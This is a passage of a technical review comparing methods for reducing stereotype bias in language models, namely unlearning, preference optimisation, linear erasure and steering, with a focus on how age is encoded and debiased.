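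The training loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

- **Forget.** If r is the new probability of a stereotypical text divided by its original probability, this part is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive constant. It falls as the text becomes less likely, but flattens out as r approaches zero. A simpler loss that always rewarded lower probabilities could push the model until it produced nonsense.
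- **Retain.** This is the ordinary training loss on counter-stereotypical texts, which makes them more likely.
- **Stay close.** This part penalises changes in the model's predictions on unrelated text.

The first two parts push in the same direction, so they could eventually make the model prefer counter-stereotypes. To guard against this, BiasUnlearn mixes a few counter-stereotypical texts into the forget set and swaps the forget and retain sets for any type of bias whose stereotype score falls below 50. The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotypical option to the counter-stereotypical one, so 50 means no overall preference.

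The table compares BiasUnlearn with BiasEdit, which trains small networks to compute changes to a model's weights. The language score is the percentage of items on which the model assigns a higher probability to a meaningful option than to the meaningless one.

| Model | Method | Stereotype score | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 67.7 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | BiasEdit | 45.2 | −26.1 |
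| Llama 3 8B | BiasUnlearn | 51.7 | −0.4 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 65.2 | – |
| Mistral 7B | BiasEdit | 45.9 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | BiasUnlearn | 49.9 | −1.4 |

All parts of the method seem to matter. In GPT-2 Large, removing the retain loss reduced the language score after 1,000 steps from 93.0 to 57.7. Removing the penalty on unrelated text lowered the stereotype score to 43.1, and removing the counter-stereotypes from the forget set lowered it to 44.7. Both scores mean that the bias had reversed.

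BiasUnlearn trains on one part of StereoSet and aims for a score of 50, so a score near 50 on another part is not very surprising. CrowS-Pairs, a separate set of sentence pairs, is a better test. Llama 3's CrowS-Pairs scores fell from 60.3 to 49.6 for gender, from 59.1 to 50.3 for race and from 74.3 to 52.4 for religion. BBQ bias scores also fell in instruction-tuned versions of the models.

A model can score 50 and still have strong preferences, for example if it always chooses the stereotype for half of the items and the counter-stereotype for the other half.

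Liu and colleagues then added the weight changes learned on each base model to its instruction-tuned version. Without further training, the stereotype score fell from 66.0 to 50.8 for Llama and from 65.2 to 53.6 for Mistral. They infer that the bias forms during the original training and survives instruction tuning. This seems right, since the same correction works on both versions. They also suggest that the method separates bias from the underlying representations without rebuilding them, but the transfer doesn't establish this because they did not probe the activations.

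### Supervised examples and preferences

Two common kinds of fine-tuning learn from different data. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of good examples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and minimises

−log σ(β[log r(preferred) − log r(rejected)]),

where r is again the new probability divided by the original one, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on how the two answers change relative to each other.

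Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, compared the two on a sentence-completion task. People often describe men with "agentic" words, such as "confident", and women with "communal" ones, such as "caring". The model had to complete openings such as "The nurse was" in 8 to 15 words, using at least one of ten agentic words and one of ten communal words. The prompt did not mention this requirement, so the model had to learn it in training.

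Mahesh trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1 8B on 15 occupations and kept five for validation. Supervised training used 750 sentences built from 18 templates, each containing both kinds of word. DPO used 750 pairs in which the preferred text contained both kinds and the rejected text was unbalanced, for example containing only agentic words.

| Method | Both kinds of word | Only one kind | Neither |
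|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| DPO | 4.5% | 29.2% | 66.3% |
| INLP on the final activations | 0.1% | 4.8% | 95.1% |

Mahesh concludes that preference learning cannot teach a model to combine two requirements, because a preference ranks answers without specifying what every answer must contain. This argument has some merit. A model that wrote balanced sentences 4% of the time, one-sided ones 1% of the time and neutral ones the rest of the time would satisfy the preference but still fail the task. The training pairs did little to discourage neutral sentences.

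But the model did not learn even the preference well. Its one-sided sentences outnumbered its balanced ones by more than six to one. The training may have been too weak, since DPO's learning rate was a quarter of the rate used for supervised training. Mahesh also reports no results for the same Llama model without intervention, so it is unclear how much DPO or INLP changed its output. GPT-4o used neither kind of word in 87% of its sentences, so INLP may have removed less than its 95% suggests.

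Liu and colleagues found almost the opposite on StereoSet. DPO lowered the stereotype score past 50, reversing the bias, while supervised training had trouble lowering it to 50. The difference probably comes from the tasks. StereoSet measures which of two sentences a model gives a higher probability, which is close to what DPO trains. Mahesh's task requires a particular form of sentence, which supervised examples demonstrate directly. Liu and colleagues also used equal numbers of stereotypical and counter-stereotypical texts for supervised training, so it did little to push the model toward either.

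Neither result shows which method makes a model fairer in use. A model that calls every nurse "confident and caring" has learned to repeat a stock phrase, and it could still favor male applicants for a job.

### Dialect: better alone, worse side by side

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning carries over to a different way of asking the same question. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a Standard American English version that expresses the same intent. Models rated the content from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and incoherence.

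Before fine-tuning, the models rated the African American English versions less favourably than the standard ones, and the gap was usually wider when the models rated both versions together. In these side-by-side ratings, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the standard versions an average of 1.93 for incoherence and the African American English versions 3.14. One pair differed mainly in spelling, punctuation and a missing "is", yet the two versions received 2 and 5.

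Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B with LoRA to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version when rating it alone. The difference between dialects shrank for half of the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time. When it rated the two versions side by side, the difference shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The paper's text and captions are inconsistent about which traits improved in the one-at-a-time test, so only the count is usable.

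The model refused far less often after fine-tuning, which complicates even that count. When given tweets one at a time, it refused to rate 42% of the African American English tweets and 39% of the standard English ones before fine-tuning, compared with 5.5% and 2.9% afterwards. The averages before and after may therefore cover quite different tweets.

Each training example contained only one tweet. The model could have learned to give similar scores in that format while still relying on dialect when prompted to make a comparison. If so, the training changed how the model uses dialect in one setting without removing dialect from its activations, though the study did not examine them. The failure matters for hiring because employers often rank candidates against each other.

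### Spillover from one bias to another

A method that reduces the targeted bias may still increase others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten models, each time targeting gender, profession, race or religion. That made 160 experiments. After each one, they measured all four types of bias on StereoSet with a combined score:

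language score × min(s, 100 − s) / 50,

where s is the stereotype score. The combined score improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of experiments. For the other three biases, it became significantly worse in 31.5% of comparisons. Targeting race, for example, lowered the score for profession by an average of 3.2 points.

The combined score can get worse even when bias does not increase. A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has a combined score of 72. If its language score drops to 80 and its stereotype score stays at 60, the combined score drops to 64. Some of the spillover is probably a general loss of coherence, which was usually larger in smaller models.

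BiasEdit was the only one of the four methods that changed weights. Of the others, one projected out a direction at one layer, another did so at five layers, and the third added an anti-bias instruction to the prompt. BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of runs, compared with 35% to 45% for the others. An intervention with no real effect would lower the score about half the time by chance, so only BiasEdit clearly worked by this measure. Its effects also varied the most, and in one run the language score for an untargeted bias fell by more than 20%.

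Chand and colleagues attribute the spillover to entanglement. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much the directions for different attributes overlap. Religion showed some of the largest spillovers, but it had only 78 test items, so one changed answer shifts its stereotype score by 1.3 points.

The study did not include ordinary fine-tuning, so its percentages don't apply directly to methods like BiasUnlearn. Training on several biases at once might avoid some spillover, because BiasUnlearn can correct overshoot in each one separately. This correction doesn't cover attributes missing from the training data, such as age.

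### Does the encoding change, or only the answers?

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured how easily a probe can learn gender from a model before and after debiasing. They trained a probe on growing portions of the biography dataset and counted how many bits it would take to transmit the gender labels with the probe's help. Without the probe, each label takes one bit. A compression of 20 means that the labels take a twentieth as many bits with the probe, so higher compression means that gender is easier to read from the model.

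One of the debiasing methods was counterfactual data augmentation, which changes the gendered words in training texts. The table compares two ways of applying it to BERT-large. The neutrality score comes from DiFair, a benchmark of gender bias in a model's outputs, and the best possible score is 100.

| BERT-large | Compression in the last layer | Neutrality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.08 | 58.7 |
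| Extra training on altered text | 20.34 | 84.6 |
| Training from the start on altered text | 11.98 | 84.3 |

The two debiased models were about equally neutral in their outputs, although gender was much easier to read in one than in the other. A large improvement in outputs therefore doesn't require an equally large change in the encoding. Even at a compression of 11.98, each label takes only 0.08 bits, so the probe could still predict gender very well. Other methods did not reliably reduce compression. In BERT-base, for example, extra training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, raised compression from 23.47 to 24.63.

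Fine-tuning can change how a model encodes gender even when that isn't the goal. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained models to classify professions, gender became substantially harder to detect in the models' internal representations, especially in the last layers. They suggest that much of the remaining bias in such systems comes from the final classifier. It is less clear whether the same happens in generative models, because the study covered only models that process a whole text at once.

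Newer evidence from generative models shows the encoding and the outputs changing together. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on harmless and harmful data, and also blended the weights of the two resulting versions in various proportions. They then measured whether sentences about a social group had moved closer to positive or negative descriptions of people.

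Fine-tuning can rearrange a model's whole activation space, so raw positions are hard to compare between versions. Jeliński and colleagues therefore described each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed reference sentences. They counted it as an increase in internal bias if a group's sentences moved towards the negative descriptions.

Internal bias and measured bias in outputs rose together in 15 of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and training method. The strongest correlation had a size of 0.84, for a fully fine-tuned Llama model on a test of agreement with stereotypes. With LoRA, the relationship was usually weaker, and for Gemma it disappeared on two of the three benchmarks.

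These correlations are weaker evidence about debiasing than they may seem. The fine-tuning mostly added bias, and removing bias may not reverse the same changes. In 21 separately trained versions of Llama, both the internal measure and the stereotype score jumped once 10% of the training data was harmful, so the measure mainly detected whether harmful training had occurred. Jeliński and colleagues point out that some of the shift may reflect how readily a model refuses, and they leave open whether the internal change causes the biased output. They measured only the last layer, which is so close to the output that some relationship between the two is almost inevitable.

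The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured how easily a probe can read gender, while Jeliński and colleagues measured whether a group is close to praise or to insults. Fine-tuning could weaken a group's link to praise or insults while keeping the gender information that a general assistant would need.

If it does, the bias may be easy to restore. The tiny adapter that made Gemma discriminate in mortgage decisions shows that a model needs little training to start using information it already encodes. Researchers could test a debiased model by fine-tuning it briefly on unrelated data and measuring the bias again. They could also push its activations along the original gender direction at a middle layer. If the stereotyped answers returned at the same strength that produced them before debiasing, the later layers would still be using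 gender as they did before.

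## Age: how it is encoded and what reduces age bias

Most experiments on removing gender or race compare two groups, but age is a quantity, and many people are neither young nor old. A model's associations with these people may not fall between its associations with the young and the old. For example, it could associate both teenagers and 80-year-olds with needing help, but 50-year-olds with being in charge.

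Users may reveal their age by stating it, giving their year of birth, or mentioning a stage of life, such as school, a first child or retirement. A name that was popular in the 1940s also suggests an age. These cues don't necessarily change a model's activations in the same direction.

AI fairness researchers have studied age far less than gender or race, as Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*. Most work on age concerns models' outputs, and only a little examines activations.

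### How erasure can miss the middle

Suppose that activations have two numbers and that three equally large age groups have the averages in the first column of this table:

| Group | Average before erasure | After deleting the young–old direction | After erasing with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.67) |
| Middle-aged | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.67) |
| Old | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.67) |

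The young and old averages differ only in the first number, so a researcher who labels only these two groups will delete that number. The erasure will look complete because a linear probe can no longer tell young people from old ones, but the second number still separates middle-aged people from everyone else, and a model could use it to treat 50-year-olds differently. With three labels, LEACE makes all three averages equal, which removes both numbers.

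An encoding like this can look non-linear to someone who has found only one direction. Middle-aged people lie between the other groups along the young–old direction, so picking them out takes a cut-off on each side, and a linear classifier has only one cut-off. Given the numbers for both directions, it can pick out the middle-aged by checking whether the second number is below 0.5.

Replacing the labels with a numerical age does not solve the problem. If we code the three groups as −1, 0 and 1, the code has a covariance of 2/3 with the first number in the activation and zero with the second. An eraser that removes all covariance with this code therefore deletes only the first number. Adding the square of the code as a second label would help, because the square is 1 for young and old people and 0 for the middle-aged, and so covaries with the second number.

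The curve also matters for methods that move activations instead of deleting directions. The midpoint between young and old is (0, 1), which is not the average of any group, so moving everyone there could give the model activations unlike those it normally receives. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes an alternative for concepts with a natural order. The researchers computed the average activation in Llama 3.1 8B for each value of a concept, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and moved activations along it. In the example, such a curve from young to old would pass through (0, 0), where the middle-aged people are.

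The number of directions an eraser must remove depends on how the model arranges ages. If the average representations for all ages lie on a straight line, removing one direction is enough, however many age brackets the researcher uses. If they lie on a curve, erasing with k brackets can remove up to k − 1 directions, along with more of the other information those directions carry.

### Is age a line or a curve?

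*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) comes closest to directly testing how a language model encodes age. The researchers put 99 different ages into the sentence "They are {age} years old." and recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last token in layer 19. They classify the ages as lying on a line and the days of the week as lying on a circle.

To test whether the model uses such arrangements, they kept the directions that accounted for 90% of the variation, sorted the values into 5 to 10 bins, and moved an activation step by step from one bin's average to the next. The path between averages can bend, so the test would also work if the ages lay on a curve. So "line" in this classification may mean only that the ages form a sequence with two ends.

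The sentences also differ only in a number, so the line may represent the number more than the person. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) found that small neural networks had no clear advantage over linear probes at predicting a number's value from activations. If "71" has much the same effect in "They are 71 years old" as in "They paid 71 dollars", deleting the line would damage arithmetic and might leave other signs of age untouched. Comparing the two kinds of sentence would show how much of the line is specific to age.

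A year of birth is another numerical cue to age. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how layer 7 of GPT-2 small represents the years of the twentieth century. The researchers linked each year's activation to its ten nearest neighbours, then checked whether distance from 1900 along these links put the years in the right order. Measuring along the links allows for a curve, which a single direction would cut across. Even if a model represents years in order, it must still subtract the year of birth from the current year to get an age, so "born in 1955" and "71 years old" may affect early layers quite differently.

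No published study seems to compare linear and non-linear probes for the age of a user, or of a person described in ordinary text. Hai and Li included age among their four attributes, but trained linear probes on artificial sentences with explicit markers. We therefore don't know whether models encode realistic signs of age partly non-linearly.

Studies of human language give some reason to expect models to encode age as a gradual scale. *Aged to Perfection* (2025) predicted speakers' age groups from features of their English conversations, without using a language model's activations. A linear classifier was 73% accurate, and most of its errors were near the boundaries between groups. A model trained on text with such gradual differences could plausibly learn a scale, but the scale need not be linear.

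### What the dashboard's age probe was reading

The best-known age probe is part of the chatbot dashboard described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). The dashboard shows the chatbot's apparent estimates of a user's age and three other attributes, each with a confidence percentage. Users can correct an estimate by "pinning" a different value, and the chatbot then writes a new answer.

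The dashboard steers the model with "control" probes, which act at the end of the user's own message and are 91% to 96% accurate. Its "reading" probes act after an added prompt that asks the model about the user.

Garg compared both sets of probes with a classifier that used only counts of word fragments in the text. On a scale where zero means no improvement over that classifier, the reading probe for users' age scored 0.11. The control probes scored below zero for all four attributes, including age, so they were worse predictors than the classifier.

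The text classifier had partly learned the style of the chatbot that played the users. When Garg trained it on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations generated by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, depending on the attribute. A probe trained on such conversations may have the same weakness, and its direction could partly represent how GPT-3.5 writes when it plays a 70-year-old user.

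### Names, writing style and retirement

Indirect cues to age, such as names, affect what models do. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Name Age Perception on Job Recommendations in LLMs*, tested six models with 117 American names and 30 occupations. The models favoured older-sounding names for senior roles and younger-sounding names for jobs held mostly by young people. The bias followed how old a name sounds rather than the real ages of the people who have it, so an eraser trained on birth records could learn the wrong labels.

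Writing style can also skew a model's guess about age. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to choose whether a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man had written a formal, cautious text. The boy had written it. Claude Fable 5 chose him in 33 of 36 trials, while Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 together chose him in 20 of 126 and the woman in 72. The test used only one text, and its labels combine age with gender, but the result suggests that some models treat formality as a sign of age. Removing age from such a model's activations might also remove some information about style.

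The picture-rating experiment of Ridoy and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that a model can associate retirement with age when age isn't mentioned. They replaced the older persona with a "retired" one, gave no age, and found that the ratings shifted in much the same way. Compared picture by picture, the shifts caused by the two personas had a median correlation of 0.75. The language about memory also reappeared with the retired persona. A "cautious" persona lowered ratings across all the pictures, but its correlation with the older persona was only 0.46, so a general tendency towards negative answers does not fully explain the similarity between the retired and older personas.

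As with the sports in the career-advice experiment, the word "retired" could affect the model in two ways. It may lead the model to infer that the person is old, or the model may associate retirement directly with memories and frailty. Researchers could distinguish these effects by removing a direction learned from stated ages and running the retired persona again, because the removal should weaken only the first.

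The shared response also has little to do with how older people actually see the pictures, so the models seem to share a stereotype of age more than knowledge about it. Ridoy and colleagues used ratings from 822 people to compare age differences picture by picture, after accounting for how pleasant each picture was. The correlation between a model's age differences and the human ones was between −0.03 and 0.09, although uncertainty in the human ratings would have allowed about 0.6. The models' average correlation with one another was much higher, at 0.43. On 54 pleasant pictures flagged as sensitive, mostly nudes and erotic scenes, the older persona lowered the models' ratings by 0.85 points on average. Older people rated these pictures 0.44 points higher than younger people did, although only 25 of the raters were 60 or over.

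### Is middle age in the middle?

Language models may not treat age as a simple scale, where we might expect outputs about middle-aged people to fall between those about the young and the old. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) asked GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1 to write short messages promoting fossil fuels or clean energy to four age groups. In all three models, words that express warmth, such as "caring", were most strongly associated with people aged 45 to 64. The odds ratios for Llama were 2.8 for ages 18 to 24, 4.4 for 25 to 44, 10.5 for 45 to 64 and 6.3 for 65 and over. The paper's main text reports the highest ratios for the oldest group, which contradicts its full results.

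This peak is only weak evidence, because each model wrote just 16 messages in this part of the study, four per age group. The ratios are also suspect. Each one is supposed to compare one age group with the other three combined, so all four ratios can't be well above 1, yet they are in every model.

The pattern was different in a larger set of 440 messages per model. All three models wrote less formally to people aged 18 to 24 than to the older groups, and in GPT-4o this was the only clear difference. In GPT-4o, at least, formality rose in a single step after early adulthood. Neither a peak nor a step proves that the activations encode age along a curve, because later layers could compute either one from a straight scale. But a method that assumes treatment changes steadily with age could miss both.

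Language models can also leave out middle-aged people when they write stories. Sojib and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B write 594 stories on everyday subjects, such as online banking, about "a person", "a younger adult" or "an older adult". Claude Opus 5.5 then recorded the main character's age or estimated it from clues such as career stage and family. When the prompt specified no age, the characters were mostly younger adults and rarely middle-aged.

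These models therefore treat a person of unspecified age more like a young person than someone halfway between young and old. If their activations follow the same pattern, the midpoint edit that Karvonen and Marks used for race and gender would make a job applicant who gave no age seem older.

### Erasing age in five languages

*Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) tested linear erasure on age. Its method, IMSAE, applies SAL several times. It first deletes the direction that varies most with the attribute in all languages together. It then repeats this for each language separately, using the activations changed by the earlier deletions.

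The repetition is useful because, with two labels, the covariance between activations and age points in only one direction. If age has a slightly different direction in each language, the direction computed from the pooled data may not match any of them. An eraser fitted to several kinds of token at once has the same problem.

The researchers used activations from mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, to train classifiers that detect hate speech in tweets. The data label each author as young or old, based on the author's profile. The table shows the true-positive-rate gap, in percentage points, between tweets by young and old authors:

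| Language | No erasure | SAL, same language | SAL, other languages (average) | SAL, all languages pooled | IMSAE, other languages only | IMSAE, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Spanish | 12.9 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Italian | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Polish | 8.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Portuguese | 17.6 | 19.1 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 21.0 | 13.8 |
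| Average | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 4.7 |

A single round of SAL hardly changed the average gap, and the gap grew in several languages. IMSAE with data from all languages reduced the gap in every one and changed the accuracy of hate-speech detection by at most 1.3 points. Without data from the target language, IMSAE still reduced the gap in four languages but increased it in Portuguese.

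Ordinary SAL does not seem to fail only on age. SAL fitted to the same language reduced the average gender gap from 6.7 to 5.2 points, but all of that improvement came from Polish. In the other four languages, the average gap rose from 5.5 to 5.9. IMSAE with all languages, a stronger linear method, reduced the average gap by 55% for age and 40% for gender, so on these data it worked at least as well for age as for gender.

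Some of the individual figures are weak evidence. The Portuguese training set has only about 800 tweets, and the test set is at most a quarter of that size. If the test set contained 40 hateful tweets by older authors, one changed prediction would move the true-positive rate for that group by 2.5 points. The gap of 0.0 in Polish could also mean that the classifier stopped detecting hate speech by authors in either age group. If hate speech is rare in those tweets, overall accuracy would barely fall.

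The results also cover only a classifier's errors on two age groups, so they don't show whether a new probe could still predict age or how the classifier treats authors in their forties.

### Steering away from stereotyped answers

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, compared steering with LoRA fine-tuning on age and seven other attributes. They used Mistral 7B Instruct and built one steering vector per attribute from BBQ questions:

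1. Take 300 questions and pair each with two answers, given as letters, one of which is less stereotyped than the other.
2. Record the activation after each answer and subtract the more stereotyped one from the less stereotyped one.
3. Use the direction along which these differences are largest (their first principal component) as the steering vector.
4. Choose the layer and strength that give the best accuracy on separate questions.

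For most attributes, the vectors worked better when each prompt began with an instruction to consider the relevant bias. They worked best at layers 13 and 14, where a linear classifier also became much better at separating the two kinds of answer.

The researchers compared steering with three alternatives. One added an instruction to be fair and unbiased to each prompt. Self-Debias had the model write several answers, judge whether each was biased, and return the first that it considered unbiased. The third was LoRA, trained on the same BBQ data as the vectors. The table gives the results for age, along with MMLU scores:

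| Method | BBQ, age | CLEAR-Bias, age | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 73.8% | 50.7% |
| Fairness instruction | 55.8% | 75.7% | 34.4% |
| Self-Debias | 45.5% | 74.0% | 41.0% |
| LoRA | 56.5% | 82.9% | 27.3% |
| Steering | 67.3% | 80.0% | 46.8% |

Age had the lowest BBQ accuracy of the eight attributes before any intervention, and steering improved it the most, by 26.8 points. The improvement probably doesn't come only from the model defaulting to "cannot tell". Half of all BBQ questions are ambiguous, so a model that always gave that answer would score 50% if the test questions have the same split. Separate scores for ambiguous and unambiguous questions would show how much each contributed to the improvement.

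CLEAR-Bias measures how often a model avoids stereotyped answers when the prompt uses known tricks for getting around its safeguards. LoRA did slightly better than steering on this benchmark. It has 2,520 questions on six attributes, so if the questions are evenly divided, LoRA's lead on age is about 12 answers out of 420.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that LoRA training destroyed most of the model's ability to answer exam questions. The model scored 27.3% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. Siddique and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on BBQ, but they tested only one LoRA configuration. Liu and colleagues' BiasUnlearn adapters reduced stereotyping with little loss of language ability. So although steering beat this LoRA model, we don't know how it would compare with better fine-tuning.

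The success of steering also doesn't show that the model encodes age linearly. Both activations in a pair come after the same question about the same people, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of what the model represents about their ages. What remains is the difference between giving a stereotyped answer and a less stereotyped one. This difference may include a tendency to choose the older person, but it is not a direction from young people to old people. The linear classifier's high accuracy likewise measures how well it separates the two kinds of answer.

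This may be good news for reducing age bias, because the vector changes how the model answers without requiring anyone to find out how it represents age, and the model can presumably still tell that a patient is 80. However, both benchmarks consist largely of short questions about stereotypes, and the study didn't test whether the vector reduces bias in everyday decisions, such as choosing whom to interview.

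### Fine-tuning on other biases

Fine-tuning that targets gender and race might also reduce age bias, if the biases share a cause. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, provide a small test of this. Their method, HEIMAT, first has a model complete sentences about people, which reveals the groups that it associates with each situation. It then builds sets of n prompts that differ only in the group they mention, and trains the model to minimise

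(1/n) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄),

where pᵢ is the model's distribution over possible next words for prompt i, p̄ is the average of these distributions, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The loss is zero when the model makes the same predictions for every group.

Lan and colleagues trained only on gender and race but scored the models on all nine categories of CrowS-Pairs, where 50 means no overall preference for stereotypes. The scores for age were:

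| Model | Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | English | 55.2 | 63.2 |
| ALBERT | English | 66.5 | 55.2 |
| TinyBERT | English | 58.6 | 46.0 |
| CamemBERT | French | 53.3 | 52.2 |
| FrALBERT | French | 38.9 | 45.6 |

The age scores of four of the five models moved closer to 50, which Lan and colleagues take as a sign that different biases are related inside the models. But BERT's age bias got worse, even as its gender score reached exactly 50. The scores are consistent with only about 90 age pairs per language, in which case CamemBERT's score changed because of a single pair and BERT's because of about seven. The test is too small to show that training on other attributes reduces age bias, and BERT's result is a reason to measure age separately.

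### Rewards, debates and instructions

Two studies aim specifically to reduce age bias. *AGR* (2024) changes a model's weights by fine-tuning it with a reward that encourages equally good answers for different age groups. Few datasets of instructions and preferred answers about age existed, so the researchers built their own. They report more accurate answers and smaller differences between the groups.

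By contrast, *Mitigating Age-Related Bias in Large Language Models* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In one version, a model assesses and corrects its own answers. In another, several models debate an answer until they agree. The method can also rewrite the context from another person's perspective, so that the model considers how an answer would suit someone of a different age. The researchers report that the approach significantly reduced age bias on several datasets and beat existing techniques. However, they also mention reinforcement learning and call FairLLM, the result, a trained model, so it is unclear whether every part works without training.

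Self-correction did not help in the picture-rating task. Ridoy and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna Pro not to rely on age stereotypes and, in a separate test, had one copy of the model criticise another copy's draft ratings. With these methods, the predicted difference between older and younger people had the right sign for 42% of pictures, compared with 51% for the original 17 models. The critic flagged about 70% of the drafts, but this mainly raised the older persona's ratings for pictures in general.

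Showing the model how people of different ages had rated other pictures worked better, giving the right sign for 83% of pictures. But on 600 new pictures, one of these methods got the sign right 85% of the time, while a simple rule based only on how pleasant people found each picture got it right 94% of the time. The model may have learned little about age beyond that rule. Still, the contrast with self-correction suggests that a model needs facts about older people to correct a false stereotype, not just a reminder to be fair.

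### Does age bias need fine-tuning?

One round of linear erasure often failed, but several rounds worked much better, and the most successful intervention on BBQ added a fixed vector. The available results therefore don't support the idea that age is too complicated for linear methods and that only fine-tuning can deal with it. No experiment has shown that non-linear information about age survives thorough linear erasure and causes biased decisions.

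Linear methods could still work even if ages were arranged along a curve. In the three-group example, a linear eraser with the right labels removes all the differences between the groups' averages. To do so, it must remove an extra dimension, which may also carry information about retirement, health or family. Whether losing that information is acceptable depends on the task.

The variety of age cues seems a more serious obstacle, and it affects fine-tuning too. A model trained to ignore stated ages may still respond to an old-fashioned name or a graduation date, just as the model trained on single tweets still responded to dialect when it compared two tweets. We shouldn't expect either approach to cover cues unlike any in its training data.

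A better argument for fine-tuning is that it could in principle teach a model when to use age and when to ignore it. But none of these studies measured whether a fine-tuned model stops using age in hiring and still uses it correctly in medicine. An edit applied only in hiring tasks would also provide part of this benefit.

A proper comparison would use CVs from people aged 20 to 80, with each CV revealing age through only one kind of cue. Using only the CVs that state an age, researchers could fit one eraser to the labels "young" and "old", fit another to six age brackets, and fine-tune a copy of the model. They would then test all three on CVs that reveal age only through birth years, names or life stages, and compare interview rates at 30, 50 and 70. New linear and non-linear probes would show what age information each eraser had left. If linear probes could no longer predict age after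 the six-bracket eraser was applied, but non-linear probes could, and interview rates still differed, that would be good evidence that linear methods are not enough. If the eraser worked on stated ages but failed on names, the problem would lie in its training data, and a more powerful method would not solve it.
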